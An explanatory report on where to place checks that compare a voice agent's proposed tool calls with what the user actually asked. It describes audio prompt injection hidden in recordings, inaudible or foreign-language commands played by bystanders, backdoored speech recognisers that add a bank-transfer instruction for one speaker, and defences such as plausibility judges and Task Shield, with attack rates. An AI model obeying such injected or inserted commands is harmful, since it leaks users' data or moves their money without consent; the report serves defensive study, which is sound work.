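# Checking voice-agent actions against the conversation before they run

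## How a voice agent turns sound into an action, and where a check can stand

A voice agent is an AI system that takes spoken input and can act through software tools. When a user asks it aloud to move an appointment, send an email or unlock the front door, it works out which software to use and what instructions to send. But the user is rarely the only source of sound. An injected command is an instruction that the agent receives but the user did not give. Someone may have hidden it in a recording, another person may have spoken it, or a tampered speech model may have inserted it. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered recordings so that commercial voice agents carried out actions their users had not requested. Developers can put checks between the sound and the action, and what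 a check can catch depends a good deal on where in the process it sits.

In an invented example, a user has a recording of a project meeting and says to the agent, "Summarise this meeting for me." The agent has tools for reading the user's calendar and sending email. After processing the recording, it proposes to email the calendar to an address the user has never written to.

### From the microphone to the tool call

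The first steps are much the same in every design. OpenAI's *Realtime* reference describes an interface that developers use to stream speech to OpenAI's models. Incoming sound collects in a buffer, and a detector uses the volume to identify when speech has started and stopped. The server then adds the contents of the buffer to the conversation as a new *user* message, regardless of who was speaking. If the microphone picked up a colleague or a television along with the user, the server labels their words as the user's too.

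After that the designs differ. In a cascaded system, a speech recogniser writes a transcript and a language model reads it, along with the earlier conversation and a list of the tools it may use. *From Text to Voice* (Laskar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out a practical advantage: an engineer can read the transcript to tell whether a failure began in the recogniser, in the choice of tool or in the details filled in for that tool. OpenAI's *Voice agents* guide recommends the same design, which it calls "chained", to developers who want to store the transcript and run policy checks on it before the language model responds.

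The transcript is still an incomplete record, because it leaves out the voice. A line spoken by a stranger looks the same as one spoken by the user. The transcript also doesn't prove that anyone said those words. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) showed in *You Are the Trigger* that a tampered recogniser can insert an instruction nobody spoke.

An audio-language model takes sound as input without first transcribing it. Chen and colleagues describe the main ways of building one. Some models convert the sound into discrete tokens, the small units in which a language model takes its input. Others convert it into continuous numerical features and map those into the space the model uses for text, and at least one does both. A single network then processes the converted sound together with any text. It can go from a spoken sentence to a proposed action without producing a transcript.

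Developers can still request a transcript, but in OpenAI's interface a separate recogniser produces it, sometimes only after the model has responded. The documentation tells developers to treat it as a "rough guide", and it is off by default, according to the software reference *Class RealtimeAudioConfig.Input.Transcription*. In an example from OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025), the recogniser wrote "I had otoo accident", while the model correctly took the caller to mean an auto accident. That error is harmless, but it shows that a check based on the transcript uses different evidence from the model, and in some cases the transcript will get the injected command wrong or leave it out.

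OpenAI suggests asking the same model, in a separate request, to transcribe what the user said. In its worked examples, this costs 3 to 5 times as much as ordinary transcription if the model handles only the latest turn, and 16 to 22 times as much if it gets the whole session. The method reduces the mismatch but looks weaker as a safeguard, because a model that has been misled by a doctored recording may well be misled again when it transcribes the same audio.

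The two designs are less distinct than the diagrams suggest. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared speech models with cascades built on the same underlying language model, and found that Ultravox was almost indistinguishable from its cascade, while Qwen2-Audio behaved quite differently. Some agents are hybrids, such as OpenAI's GPT-Live, which handles the spoken conversation and passes reasoning and tool use to a separate backend. According to OpenAI, if the developer runs that backend, the signal that hands over a task does not contain the user's words, so the application has to reconstruct the request from transcript fragments that may contain mistakes. For someone designing a check, what written record exists at the moment of action and which component wrote it matter more than the architecture's label.

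All of these routes end in a tool call, a structured request for software to do something. It has a name, a set of arguments and usually an identifier for matching the result to the request. In the invented example, the name might be "send email", and the arguments would be the recipient's address, the text and the attached calendar. The call does nothing by itself. According to Google's *Configure Gemini capabilities*, the model generates the call, and the developer's application executes the code and sends the result back. After the model generates the call and before the application executes it, the action is fully specified but has not happened yet.

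Some tools leave no such gap because they run on the provider's own servers. Google's built-in web search retrieves information automatically, and OpenAI runs hosted tools such as web search and file search without waiting for the application. *Hiding Tool Latency in On-Device Cascaded Voice Agent through Speculative Execution* (2026) describes an agent that saves time by starting tool calls while the recogniser is still transcribing. A check that waits for the finished sentence would come too late for such a call. That may be tolerable for a weather lookup but not for sending an email, so a developer who wants both speed and safety has to decide which tools may start early.

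Many requests also take more than one call. *VoiceAgentBench* (Jain, Shukla and colleagues, 2025), a test of spoken tool use, includes chains in which each step depends on the one before, such as finding the user's location and then booking a cab. The invented example is also a chain, because the agent must read the calendar before it can send it. Reading a calendar is ordinary for an assistant, so a check of that call alone would probably allow it.

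### Material to analyse and instructions to follow

A request for a summary can end in an email because the instruction and the material to be summarised can reach the model through the same audio channel. Chen and colleagues distinguish two uses of these models, audio analysis and voice chat. In audio analysis, the sound is material for the model to describe, transcribe or answer questions about. In voice chat, it can be the instruction, the material, or both at once, as when a user says "summarise this" and then plays a meeting.

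The model has no dependable way to tell the user's request from the meeting audio. Both become tokens or features in the same input stream, the same network processes them, and nothing in the stream authenticates the user's instructions. Training gives the model a tendency to treat some parts as orders and others as content, based on wording, position and context. This tendency is usually right, but an attacker can try to overcome it. Chen and colleagues call the boundary between instruction and data "blurred" and consider the weakness especially pronounced where sound can serve as either.

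An agent that summarizes a meeting has to report the commands people give in it without acting on them. For example, a good summary should include "Send the revised budget to the finance team by Friday." Meetings contain many such commands, so stripping out everything that resembles one would remove content the summary needs.

A cascaded system has the same difficulty. Its recogniser turns the recording into text, and the language model must then keep two pieces of text apart. The developer can help somewhat, because an application that knows which file the text came from can label it as quoted material. But the label is more text for the same model to interpret, and nothing forces the model to follow it.

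### Trusted and untrusted context

The conversational context is everything the user and the agent have said so far, plus any outside material the agent has taken in. It can be larger than the transcript suggests. By default, GPT-Live holds up to 128,000 tokens. According to OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions*, these include the developer's instructions, the text of the conversation and audio tokens that do not appear in the transcript.

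For the purpose of checking actions, the user's own requests are the trusted part of the context. Recordings, other people's voices and messages that the agent reads aloud are untrusted. Trust here means authority to direct the agent, which a source can lack even if it is accurate. Accurate meeting minutes, for example, don't give anyone the right to send the user's calendar anywhere. The developer's instructions have their own authority, and OpenAI advises keeping them separate from user messages and from factual results. The agent's own replies are harder to classify because they can contain untrusted material. If the agent has just summarised a recording, a careful check would treat the part of its reply that came from the recording as untrusted too.

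How easily a developer can separate the user's speech from other audio depends on how the sound arrived. When the user uploads a file, the file marks the boundary. An online meeting may deliver each participant on a separate stream, which helps, although Chen and colleagues list such meetings among the places where an attacker could speak to the agent directly. They also mention agents that fetch audio from web pages and messages on their own, so the user may not know there was a recording. The hardest case is probably an open room where a single microphone picks up the user, a guest and a loudspeaker in one signal.

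Google describes a feature that lets its Gemini model "co-listen" to an audio file and answer questions about it later in the conversation, so an instruction buried in the file can still be in the context after the user has moved on to something else. The user's own words, however, may be lost. OpenAI explains that when a GPT-Live session has used more than 90% of its context, a fresh copy of the voice engine takes over with the original instructions and at most 8,192 tokens of conversation history, some of it possibly summarized. A check that needs the exact wording or sound of the request should therefore work from the application's own record. A session leaves a recording only if the developer has turned on storage, and that recording remains available for 30 days.

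### Four places for a check

The earliest possible check is on the sound itself. It can test whether the voice belongs to the user, whether it came from a live person or a loudspeaker, and whether anyone spoke the words at all. This check can use evidence that a transcript leaves out, but it can't take into account what the agent is about to do. In the invented example, it would detect several unfamiliar voices, which would prove nothing because the user gave the agent audio of a meeting.

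A plausibility check tests whether a proposed tool call follows from what the user asked for. The model or program that runs the check is called the judge. Unlike a check on the audio, the judge doesn't need to detect anything suspicious in the sound. If the user asked the agent to "summarise this meeting" and the agent proposes to "email the calendar to this address", the judge can flag that the action doesn't follow from the request. The judge does need a faithful record of the request, so it matters a great deal who wrote the transcript.

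The application can also ask the user to approve a stated action before it runs. This step, called confirmation, checks the action with the only person who knows what the user wanted. The user should preferably answer through an independent channel, one that the suspect audio cannot reach, such as a button on a phone.

The last place for a check is in the rules for executing the tool. These rules sit in ordinary program code and can apply no matter what anyone has said. An email tool might refuse every address outside the user's contacts, or an agent might be unable to perform some high-consequence actions, meaning those that are costly or hard to undo, like a payment. OpenAI tells developers to enforce permissions and required confirmations in the application, because a new instruction to the voice model can change what it says but does not cancel work already under way in the backend.

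When a tool runs outside the application, checks may be possible at only some of these points. For certain external tools, OpenAI's system sends an approval request that the application answers with true or false, so the application can again check the action before it runs. If a provider offers no such approval step, the developer can only choose whether to give the agent that tool.

### How to count a check's mistakes

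Two rates measure how well a check works. The detection rate is the share of injected commands that the check flags, so a check that flags 45 out of 50 has a rate of 90%. The false alarm rate is the share of legitimate commands that it flags, so 20 flags among 1,000 legitimate commands make a rate of 2%. Both rates are needed, because a check that flagged every command would have a perfect detection rate but be useless. A third quantity, the base rate, is the share of all commands that are injected. It depends on the agent's surroundings rather than the check, and it largely determines what share of the alarms a user sees are real.

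These definitions fit badly when a voice agent gets an honest request slightly wrong, which happens often. Laskar and colleagues gave seven models the same tasks as text and as synthetic speech. On a set of 313 conversational examples, scores were 1.8 to 4.8 points lower with speech, depending on the model, and the failures were most often in the argument values. The best systems that Jain and colleagues tested filled in only 60.6% of parameters correctly on average in English. A strange address in an email call may therefore come from an injected command or from a colleague's name that the agent misheard. If a check flags the misheard name, the flag counts as a false alarm under these definitions, because the user did give the command. But the user would probably welcome the flag, since it could keep a calendar from going to the wrong person.

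## Commands the user never gave, and how well they fit the conversation

A plausibility check can only catch an action that looks out of place. It could catch the calendar email in the invented example, which has nothing to do with the summary the user asked for. But when a dinner guest tells the agent to book the restaurant everyone has been talking about, the booking fits the conversation even though the user didn't ask for it. Researchers have measured several ways for commands like these to reach an agent. Only some of these put the command's words in the transcript, and the resulting actions differ widely in how well they fit the conversation.

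### Sound hidden in a recording

Chen and colleagues presented their attack, AudioHijack, at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026. The attacker can alter a recording before it reaches the agent, but can't hear or change the user's request. In the main tests, the altered audio lasted 15 seconds. The researchers tested each recording with 100 user instructions, some typed and some spoken, that they had not used when making it.

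The tests covered 13 audio-language models. Ten of the target responses, such as refusing a reasonable request, repeating a false fact or passing on a phishing link, involved no tools. Over 13,000 trials, attempts to produce these responses succeeded 84 to 94% of the time on average, depending on the type of misbehaviour. SpeechGPT was much harder to mislead, with success rates of 15 to 42%.

Only three of the models could use tools. The researchers gave them four: searching the web, downloading a file, listing calendar entries and sending email. Average success was lowest, at 79%, for reading the calendar and emailing its contents, and highest, at 96%, for a web search. The paper gives 79 to 96% as its overall range for the 13 models, but both figures come from these tests on three.

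A tool call counted as a success if the model made the call, wrote it in valid form, and got the name and arguments right so that it ran. The researchers multiplied the rates for these three steps. For Voxtral-Mini and the calendar email, that gave 0.63 × 0.97 × 0.96, or about 0.59. Most of the loss came from the model not making the call, and the researchers found that it often asked the user for confirmation before sending the email. The other two models, Ultravox and Phi-4-Multimodal, reached 95% and 83% on the same task.

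The team then sent altered recordings to three commercial voice agents, one from Microsoft and two from Mistral. The recordings triggered unwanted tool use 58% of the time on Microsoft's agent, 65% on one Mistral agent, and 41% on the other, which has a larger language model than the one the recordings were made for. All three rates are probably higher than an attacker would get from an untested recording, because the researchers used only recordings that had already worked on a model they ran themselves, 50 for each misbehaviour.

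To make the recording, the attacker needs the weights (the numerical values that determine a model's behavior) of the target model or a close relative. Many companies publish such weights, and the commercial results show that an attack can carry over from a published model to a related product. Chen and colleagues say that attacks still transfer poorly between unrelated families of models.

The researchers also tested standalone models and a few simple agents, but no phones or smart speakers. Futurism opened its report on the research with hackers taking over a smart speaker or phone to reach private photos and bank accounts, which goes well beyond anything in the paper. Microsoft told Futurism that the study had tested direct interactions with the model, and that developers can add further protections around it. That's a fair description of the experiment, and the success rates apply to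 systems with few or no safeguards between the model and the tool.

The attack also worked less often in longer recordings. The researchers put 15 seconds of altered sound into longer clips and tried to make a small model, Gemma-3n, respond that it couldn't hear anything. The success rate fell from 97% in a one-minute clip to 58% in a ten-minute clip, although a more determined attacker could reverse much of that drop. Most meetings last longer than ten minutes, and this test didn't involve tools, so it's hard to say how well the attack would work on the recording in the invented example.

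### Why the hidden command rarely fits

An attacker who can't hear the user can either guess the request and tune a recording to it, or make a recording designed to work whatever the user asks. In tests on Voxtral-Mini, recordings tuned to a single request succeeded 18 to 65% of the time when the user asked for something else, while the general recordings succeeded more than 77% of the time.

The second choice makes the attack practical, but it also means that the attacker has to pick the action before knowing which conversation the recording will be played in. The same recording is meant to make the agent send the same email whether the user asked for a summary, a translation or the name of a song, so the email will fit the conversation only by luck.

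The chance that a hidden command happens to fit the conversation depends on the action. Suppose, for illustration, that one conversation in 500 would naturally lead to emailing a calendar to a new address, and one in five to a web search. A perfect judge that knew only the conversation and the type of action could then flag nearly all the hidden calendar emails but would have to let through about a fifth of the hidden searches. The action's details also help, since a search for something the user never mentioned is odd even when a search isn't. Still, the mismatch should be largest for unusual actions, which is useful because many of the most harmful actions are unusual.

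The weak point in this reasoning is that an attacker can guess from a recording how people will use it, and choose an action they are likely to want. For example, people who upload a meeting often ask for a follow-up email. Chen and colleagues didn't measure how well their actions fitted each conversation, so the size of the usual mismatch is inferred from how the attack works.

The transcript is unlikely to help much. The alteration targets the audio-language model and leaves the original speech easy to understand. Altered speech scored 0.92 on a standard intelligibility scale with a maximum of 1. A separate recogniser would therefore probably transcribe only the meeting, though the paper doesn't report trying this. Signs of the alteration are more likely to appear in the agent's own output. In some tests, the model agreed in words to a request nobody had made, then made the tool call. In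 others, it made the call without explanation. In both cases, the log would show an action by the agent with no matching request from the user.

### A second voice under the user's speech

An attack hidden in a recording requires the user to play or upload that recording. *Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead studies a nearby attacker who plays a command while the user is talking and knows nothing about the inside of the model. The researchers wrote 200 pairs of instructions, one ordinary and one malicious, across eight everyday settings, from smart homes to managing money. They used these pairs to build AudioAgentSecurity, a benchmark with 2,160 samples of attack audio.

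The samples fall into three groups by what a person in the room would notice. Some are too high-pitched to hear. Others are audible but sound like noise or distortion. The rest are recognisable as speech, but the listener may not understand them because they are very fast or in a foreign language or dialect.

Liu and colleagues tested 11 agents, which followed the malicious instruction in 49.37% of trials on average. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, since succeeded by newer models, had the highest rate at 69.10%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest at 26.95%. Success rates varied even more by type of sound. One type of inaudible command succeeded 81.55% of the time, foreign-language commands 72.36%, and whispered commands 5.77%.

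A low rate doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is good at telling voices apart. Flash-Lite completed only 42% of ordinary requests when there was no attack, so it may have ignored the attacker for the same reason that it often failed the user. Liu and colleagues suggest that stronger models are more sensitive to hidden commands because they hear better. Their results offer some support for this, but something besides hearing must matter, because Qwen3-Omni-Flash completed 93.5% of ordinary requests, slightly more than Gemini 3 Pro, and followed the attacker only 45.10% of the time.

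The attacks also made agents less likely to complete the user's own request. On average, agents completed 75.95% of ordinary requests without interference and 25.22% under attack. An application that keeps its own record of what the user wanted could therefore check for unfinished requests as well as actions nobody asked for.

A missing result isn't a reliable sign of an attack, though. Gemini 3 Pro followed the attacker's instructions in 69.1% of trials and completed the user's request in 41%. Those add up to more than 100%, so it must have done both in at least a tenth of trials. A user who got the expected answer would have little reason to suspect anything else had happened.

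Liu and colleagues ran the agents in a sandbox, a closed test environment, with more than 50 simulated tools, and recorded which tools each agent called. They warn that a tool call in the sandbox doesn't prove that every real product would carry out the same dangerous action. They also used a language model, Qwen-Max, to help decide which instruction an agent had followed, and acknowledge that its judgements may be biased. The rates are best read as showing how often an agent accepts the wrong instruction, because whether harm follows depends on the permissions and checks in the product around the agent.

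The team also tried the attack outside the sandbox. Twenty volunteers from their own laboratory spoke to the Doubao AI Smartphone, a commercial phone with a built-in agent, while the researchers played hidden commands. Inaudible commands led to the attacker's action about 60% of the time, and few volunteers noticed anything. In separate physical tests, the average success rate across all types of sound fell from 69% when the source was directly in front of the device to 28% when it was at a right angle. The volunteer trial shows that the threat extends beyond simulations, but with only 20 people and one phone, it can't establish how often the attack would succeed in ordinary rooms.

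In a case study on the same phone, the hidden command partly matched the user's request. The user asked for the weather and a travel route. The hidden command told the phone to share the user's live location through a map app and text the link to the attacker. Opening a map app is a natural step in planning a route, so a judge that checked only which app the agent was using might well approve the command. But nothing in the request called for sending the user's location to someone else.

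Someone in the same room can also hear what the user is saying, which the maker of a recording usually can't. That person could wait for a moment when the unwanted action seems reasonable. The benchmark paired its instructions in advance, so it doesn't measure how often this would work.

The transcript may attribute the second voice's words to the user. A sudden sentence in another language would be easy to spot. However, Liu and colleagues scored the agents' actions and did not measure what an ordinary speech recogniser would transcribe from the overlapping voices. Their proposed defence separates the voices and transcribes the quieter one, so the words must be recoverable at least some of the time.

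### A recogniser that adds words for one speaker

Krčo and colleagues studied an attack that, unlike those above, adds nothing to the audio. The attacker tampers with the speech model before anyone installs it and then needs no further access. The model transcribes most people normally, but when it recognises one particular person's voice, it adds an instruction to the end of whatever that person said.

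In the researchers' main test, the added instruction asked for a bank transfer. They used two tampered speech models, Whisper-medium and Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, and 190 real recordings of the target speaker that they had not used in the tampering. They passed the transcripts to four unmodified language-model agents, OpenAI's GPT-4o and three versions of Anthropic's Claude, in a simulated banking environment.

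| | Whisper-medium | Qwen2.5-Omni 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction added when the target spoke | 93.2% | 77.4% |
| Instruction added when others spoke | 1.7% | 3.3% |
| Transfer made after insertion: GPT-4o | 57.3% | 94.8% |
| Transfer made after insertion: Claude Opus | 82.3% | 76.0% |
| Transfer made after insertion: Claude Sonnet | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Transfer made after insertion: Claude Haiku | 47.9% | 48.9% |

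The transfer rates cover only transcripts that contained the added instruction. Multiplying them by the insertion rate gives an estimate of how often the target's speech would end in a transfer. With Whisper-medium, this is roughly 45% for Haiku and 77% for Opus. The paper's abstract gives 96.9% for insertion and up to 87.5% for execution, but these figures don't match its detailed results.

The results behind these averages also varied widely. Krčo and colleagues repeated the tampering three times, and GPT-4o's rate with Whisper-medium had a standard deviation of 40.7 percentage points across the runs. The bank-transfer test used only one target speaker. In a simpler test, where the tampered model replaced the whole transcript with a set phrase, the attack worked on 90.2% of that speaker's recordings but on only 50 to 68% of recordings from four other people.

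For a check, this attack presents the opposite problem from hidden sound. The transcript contains the full command and attributes it to the user, the one person whose instructions the agent is supposed to follow. A judge that compares the proposed transfer with the transcript will conclude that the user asked for exactly that transfer. The evidence that something is wrong is in the original audio, which doesn't contain those words.

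The added instruction may still not fit the subject of the conversation. It was the same whatever the person had been talking about, so a judge that looked at the whole conversation might flag a bank transfer as out of place. But people often change the subject, and "oh, and pay the electrician" is a normal way to end a conversation about dinner. A judge that flagged every abrupt request would raise many false alarms. The experiment can't show how much the earlier conversation would help, because the agents received the altered transcript as their main instruction.

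Krčo and colleagues also trained a version that reversed the meaning of what the target said by only adding or removing a negation. It made the intended change in 35% of the target's recordings where a change was possible, compared with 1.6% for other speakers. If a user says "don't send the budget yet" and the transcript reads "do send the budget yet", the slightly odd grammar might be the only clue, and often the grammar would be normal too. The action would involve the right document and the right people, and would fit the conversation in every respect except that the user wanted the opposite.

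This version was less reliable than the one that added an instruction, and easier to detect. Tampering raised the share of words the model got wrong from 6.7% to 19.7% on one standard test with other speakers, which an organisation might notice if it measured accuracy before installing the model. A recogniser can also drop a "not" through an ordinary transcription error, which would leave a judge with the same problem.

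### Televisions, bystanders and misheard wake words

Many unwanted commands probably involve no attacker. Most measurements come from research on smart speakers, which wait for a wake word such as "Alexa" before they listen for a command. In 2020, two teams played recorded speech near such speakers and counted how often they activated by mistake.

Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, played 134 hours of television drama and comedy to seven smart speakers, twice in the United States and twice in Britain. The highest rate was 0.95 false activations an hour, or 1.43 for every 10,000 words spoken. Most activations were short, but on some devices a tenth lasted at least ten seconds, long enough to capture a sentence. Most did not recur when the team replayed the same programme, so a household couldn't easily learn which phrases to avoid.

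Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, tested 11 speakers with television shows, news and speech recordings. In 13 days of English audio, they found about 100 sounds that could wake a speaker listening for "Alexa", nearly 200 for Microsoft's "Cortana" and fewer than ten for Apple's "Hey Siri". Typical mistakes were "a lesson" for "Alexa" and "a city" for "Hey Siri". A car horn in a cartoon woke one speaker, although six hours of background noise without speech woke none.

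The large manufacturers in that test ran a second, more powerful check on their servers after the speaker woke up. This check also wrongly accepted about half of the sounds, depending on the wake word, though Microsoft's accepted only 8 of 197. A second check can therefore help a great deal, but it may also repeat the errors of the first.

A smart speaker can recognise its wake word correctly and still activate when nobody is addressing it. Four days' worth of American news contained the word "Amazon" 62 times, 49 of them about the company and the rest about fires in the rainforest. Each was a valid trigger for a speaker with "Amazon" as its wake word. Visitors can also wake a speaker. Schönherr and colleagues explain that manufacturers intended this, and that voice profiles at the time personalised the answers but did not restrict who could wake the device.

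These rates measure how often a device started listening. Neither team counted how often it then acted. Most false activations on a 2020 speaker probably led to no action because the next few words didn't match any command it supported. In newer voice agents, better recognition could reduce false activations, but a language model that tries to interpret almost any sentence might turn more of the remaining ones into actions. Some agents have no wake word and listen for as long as a session is open. The 2020 rates are useful as history but shouldn't be applied to these newer systems.

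Accidents pose a different problem for a plausibility check than attacks do. When a misheard wake word starts a new session, the user hasn't said anything yet, so there is no earlier request to compare the action with. A judge has to decide whether a transcribed fragment of real speech, perhaps from a film, sounds like something the user would say, and a line such as "call the police" might.

During an open session, there is more conversation to compare a command against, but stray words may also fit that conversation better. If a user is dictating a shopping list while a cooking programme is on, "add two onions" will look like the next item. Commands from bystanders tend to fit best, because bystanders are often part of the same conversation. They have heard the plan and know the names, and their suggestions make sense. Some of these commands are also welcome. When a partner calls out "and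 milk", the command counts as injected, but the user would probably be glad of the milk. The user would probably object if the agent acted on the same partner saying "just pay it" about a disputed bill, yet the two commands look equally plausible in a transcript.

The table shows what each source leaves for a check to find. In the last column, "tested" means researchers have tried that kind of check against that source, whether or not it worked well. "Reasoning" means the entry is inferred from the other columns and has not been tested directly.

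| Source of the command | Trace in the transcript | Fit with the dialogue | Check that could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound hidden in a recording | Probably none on the user's side; the agent may agree to a request nobody made | Usually poor, because the attacker chose the action in advance | Plausibility check and check on the sound (both tested by Chen and colleagues) |
| Second voice under the user's speech | Possibly the command's words, under the user's name | Often poor or partial; better if the attacker can hear the user | Check on the sound (tested by Liu and colleagues); plausibility check (reasoning) |
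| Tampered recogniser that adds an instruction | The whole command, under the user's name | Matches the transcript exactly, but may break with the earlier subject | Comparison with the original sound (reasoning); confirmation through an independent channel (reasoning) |
| Tampered recogniser that reverses a request | A normal request with the opposite meaning | Good | Comparison with the original sound (reasoning); confirmation that states the action (reasoning) |
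| Television or misheard wake word | A fragment of real speech, under the user's name | Often no earlier dialogue to compare; sometimes good by chance | Check for a live voice or the user's voice (reasoning); confirmation (reasoning) |
| Bystander | The whole command, under the user's name | Often good | Check for the user's voice (reasoning); confirmation (reasoning) |

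## Judging whether the action follows from what the user asked

A plausibility check compares a proposed action with the user's request, and its results depend heavily on which model judges the action and what text that model is given.

### The check, step by step

The check needs the user's requests and the proposed tool call, including its arguments. The version below combines features of several checks that researchers have built for text-based agents.

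1. Take the user's requests from the application's own record. Leave out anything that came from a recording, a web page, a message or another person.
2. Hold the proposed tool call before it runs, and list the tool and each argument.
3. Ask the judge whether any request calls for this tool, either directly or as a step towards something the user wanted.
4. Ask the judge whether each argument agrees with the requests, and where its value came from.
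5. If everything fits, run the call. If the tool or an argument clearly doesn't fit, block the call. If the judge can't tell, ask the user.
6. Do the same for the next call, even if the last one passed.

In the invented example, the record holds one request, for a summary. The agent's first call reads the calendar, which nobody asked for. But an agent might reasonably look up a meeting to see who attended, so the judge can't tell whether the call follows from the request. Asking the user about every such lookup would be tiresome, so a developer might let doubtful calls run if they only read the user's own data.

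The second call sends an email, with the calendar attached, to an address the user never mentioned. A summary doesn't require sending anything. The judge finds that neither the tool nor the arguments fit the request, so the application blocks the call.

Suppose the user had said, "Summarise this meeting and email it to the team." Sending an email fits this request, so the call passes step 3. Only step 4 can stop it, because the call would send the calendar instead of the summary, to an address that doesn't belong to anyone on the team.

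Unlike these steps, the gate described in *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) checks whether an action is dangerous. It also holds each tool call, then allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person for approval. But it searches the call's arguments for risky patterns, such as signs of a database attack, and doesn't compare the call with the user's request. It blocked all 48 attacks in the researchers' own test set and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 legitimate calls, all six of them database queries that resembled an attack. A gate like this is useful against commands that are dangerous in themselves, but it would probably not flag a payment to the wrong person.

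### A voice model that judged its own response

Chen and colleagues tested two defences related to this procedure on Voxtral-Mini, one of the models they had attacked. The first was a warning in the model's prompt to ignore injected instructions. It included an explanation of the attack, an example of a normal exchange, and an example in which a request for a transcript produced a command to delete emails. For most kinds of misbehaviour, the warning cut the attack's success rate by less than seven percentage points. The exceptions were phishing links and refusals of reasonable requests. The effect was small even though the researchers had made the attack recordings for the model without the warning and had not tried to get around it.

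The second defence was closer to a plausibility check. After the model had responded, the researchers showed it the user's instruction and its own response, and asked it to say yes or no to whether the response reflected injected instructions instead of what the user wanted. The model detected 28% of hijacked responses and wrongly flagged 4% of normal ones, which could still mean many false alarms if attacks are rare.

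The model almost never caught the agent's false claims that it couldn't hear the audio, or its refusals of ordinary requests. Chen and colleagues explain that these responses only turn the user down, and can still look as if they address the request. The model was much better at catching what they call "overtly malicious" behaviour. This seems to include phishing links and unauthorised tool calls, but the paper's text gives no separate detection rate for either.

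A check on tool calls would never run on a refusal or a false claim of deafness, because neither involves a tool. The overall rate of 0.28 may therefore understate how often this judge would have flagged the calendar email.

The test also used a weak form of the check. The attacked model, which has only 3 billion parameters, judged its own response. It gave a single verdict on the whole response, without looking separately at the tool and its arguments. Chen and colleagues don't say whether the altered recording was still in the model's input when it judged. If it was, the sound that had produced the bad response could also have influenced the verdict, and the low rate would be weaker evidence about the model's judgement.

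The experiment is good evidence against relying on a small voice model to check itself, but it doesn't show how well a separate judge would do. The same team had more success with a detector that examined the model's internal workings, though that kind of check detects signs of tampering without comparing the action to the user's request.

### Task Shield

Most of the evidence on plausibility checks comes from agents that read text, where the injected command is usually in an email, web page or document that the agent opens while working for the user. In *The Task Shield* (Association for Computational Linguistics, 2025), Jia, Wu and colleagues proposed that an agent's security system should check whether an action serves the intended tasks instead of whether it is harmful.

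Their system, Task Shield, first uses a language model to turn each user message into a list of tasks. It then extracts instructions from everything else in the conversation, including the agent's plans and the text that tools return. For each instruction or tool call *e*, a judge gives a score *s* between 0 and 1 for how much it contributes to each user task *t*. The system adds up the scores:

S(e) = Σ s(e, t), summed over all the user's tasks

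Task Shield uses a judge to score how much a tool call contributes to each of the user's tasks, and flags the call only if the scores add up to zero. An essential step scores 1, and useful preparation scores between 0 and 1. If the user asked for a meeting room, for example, checking which rooms are free would score high even though it doesn't book anything. Jia and colleagues first asked the judge for a yes or no, but it sometimes rejected legitimate preparatory steps. A flagged call doesn't run. The agent receives a message that identifies the problem and lists the user's tasks, so it can try again.

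The scoring rule may become too lenient in long conversations, because the list of user tasks keeps growing and any score above zero lets an action pass. Suppose the judge has a 2% chance of wrongly giving an injected action some credit for each task, and that these errors are independent. With one task on the list, the action has a 2% chance of passing. With 20 tasks, the chance is about 33% (1 − 0.98²⁰). A voice agent that stays on all afternoon could easily collect 20 tasks, so a developer would probably want to remove finished ones.

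Jia and colleagues tested Task Shield on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated tools for travel, office work, banking and the messaging service Slack. The table shows their results for two OpenAI models from 2024 under the strongest of three attacks.

| | No check | Task Shield |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: attacks that succeeded | 47.69% | 2.07% |
| GPT-4o: user tasks completed under attack | 50.08% | 69.79% |
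| GPT-4o: user tasks completed without an attack | 69.07% | 73.20% |
| GPT-4o-mini: attacks that succeeded | 27.19% | 2.23% |
| GPT-4o-mini: user tasks completed under attack | 49.92% | 54.53% |
| GPT-4o-mini: user tasks completed without an attack | 68.04% | 68.04% |

Task Shield stopped most attacks without reducing the number of tasks the agents finished. This doesn't show that false alarms were rare, because an agent that is wrongly stopped can try another route and still finish the task. Results were worse than average in banking, where 6.25% of attacks succeeded against each model and a single success is likely to cost the most.

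Task Shield checks both the text coming in from tools and the tool calls going out. In a further test on the Slack tasks, the researchers separated the two. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 57.14% of attacks succeeded with no check, 4.76% when the system checked only incoming text, 7.62% when it checked only tool calls, and 0.95% when it checked both. (Using both also made the typical conversation about ten times as long.)

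The figure for tool calls alone is probably the most useful one for voice agents. Checking incoming text catches an injected command only if the judge can read it, and sound hidden in a recording may leave no readable command. A voice agent would then depend on the check of its tool calls. With that check alone, 8 of 105 attacks succeeded (7.62%), which is far better than 57.14% but worse than the single success the full system allowed.

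### A separate judge, and what it should read

In the main tests, the same model served as agent and judge, but it judged in separate requests with their own instructions. Jia and colleagues also tried weaker judges. They protected a GPT-4o agent on the Slack tasks, where 92.38% of attacks succeeded without a check. A GPT-4o judge reduced this to 0.95%, GPT-4o-mini to zero and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo to 4.76%. The first two results differ by a single attack. The weaker judges interfered more with the agent's normal work. Without an attack, the agent completed 81% of its tasks with GPT-4o as the judge and 71% with either of the others.

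A judge can therefore be weaker than the agent and still stop most fixed attacks. It should also not rely on the agent's own account of what it is doing. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) warns that asking a compromised agent to explain itself is unsafe, because the agent can invent a justification for a malicious action.

Keeping that explanation away from the judge takes some care. *PlanGuard* (2026) describes a planner that sees only the user's instruction and the available tools, and works out which actions the request should need. The system blocks any tool that isn't in the plan. Correct calls can be written in slightly different ways, so a second model reviews calls that use a planned tool but don't match the plan exactly. This reviewer also reads the reasoning the agent produced before acting, which may already reflect the injected command.

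Strict isolation can make an agent less useful, because many tasks depend on what the agent learns along the way. He, Zhu and colleagues tested CaMeL, which plans without looking at outside material. No fixed attack succeeded against it, but it lost about 20% of its ability to complete tasks. Their own system, AttriGuard, also stopped every fixed attack and lost about 3%.

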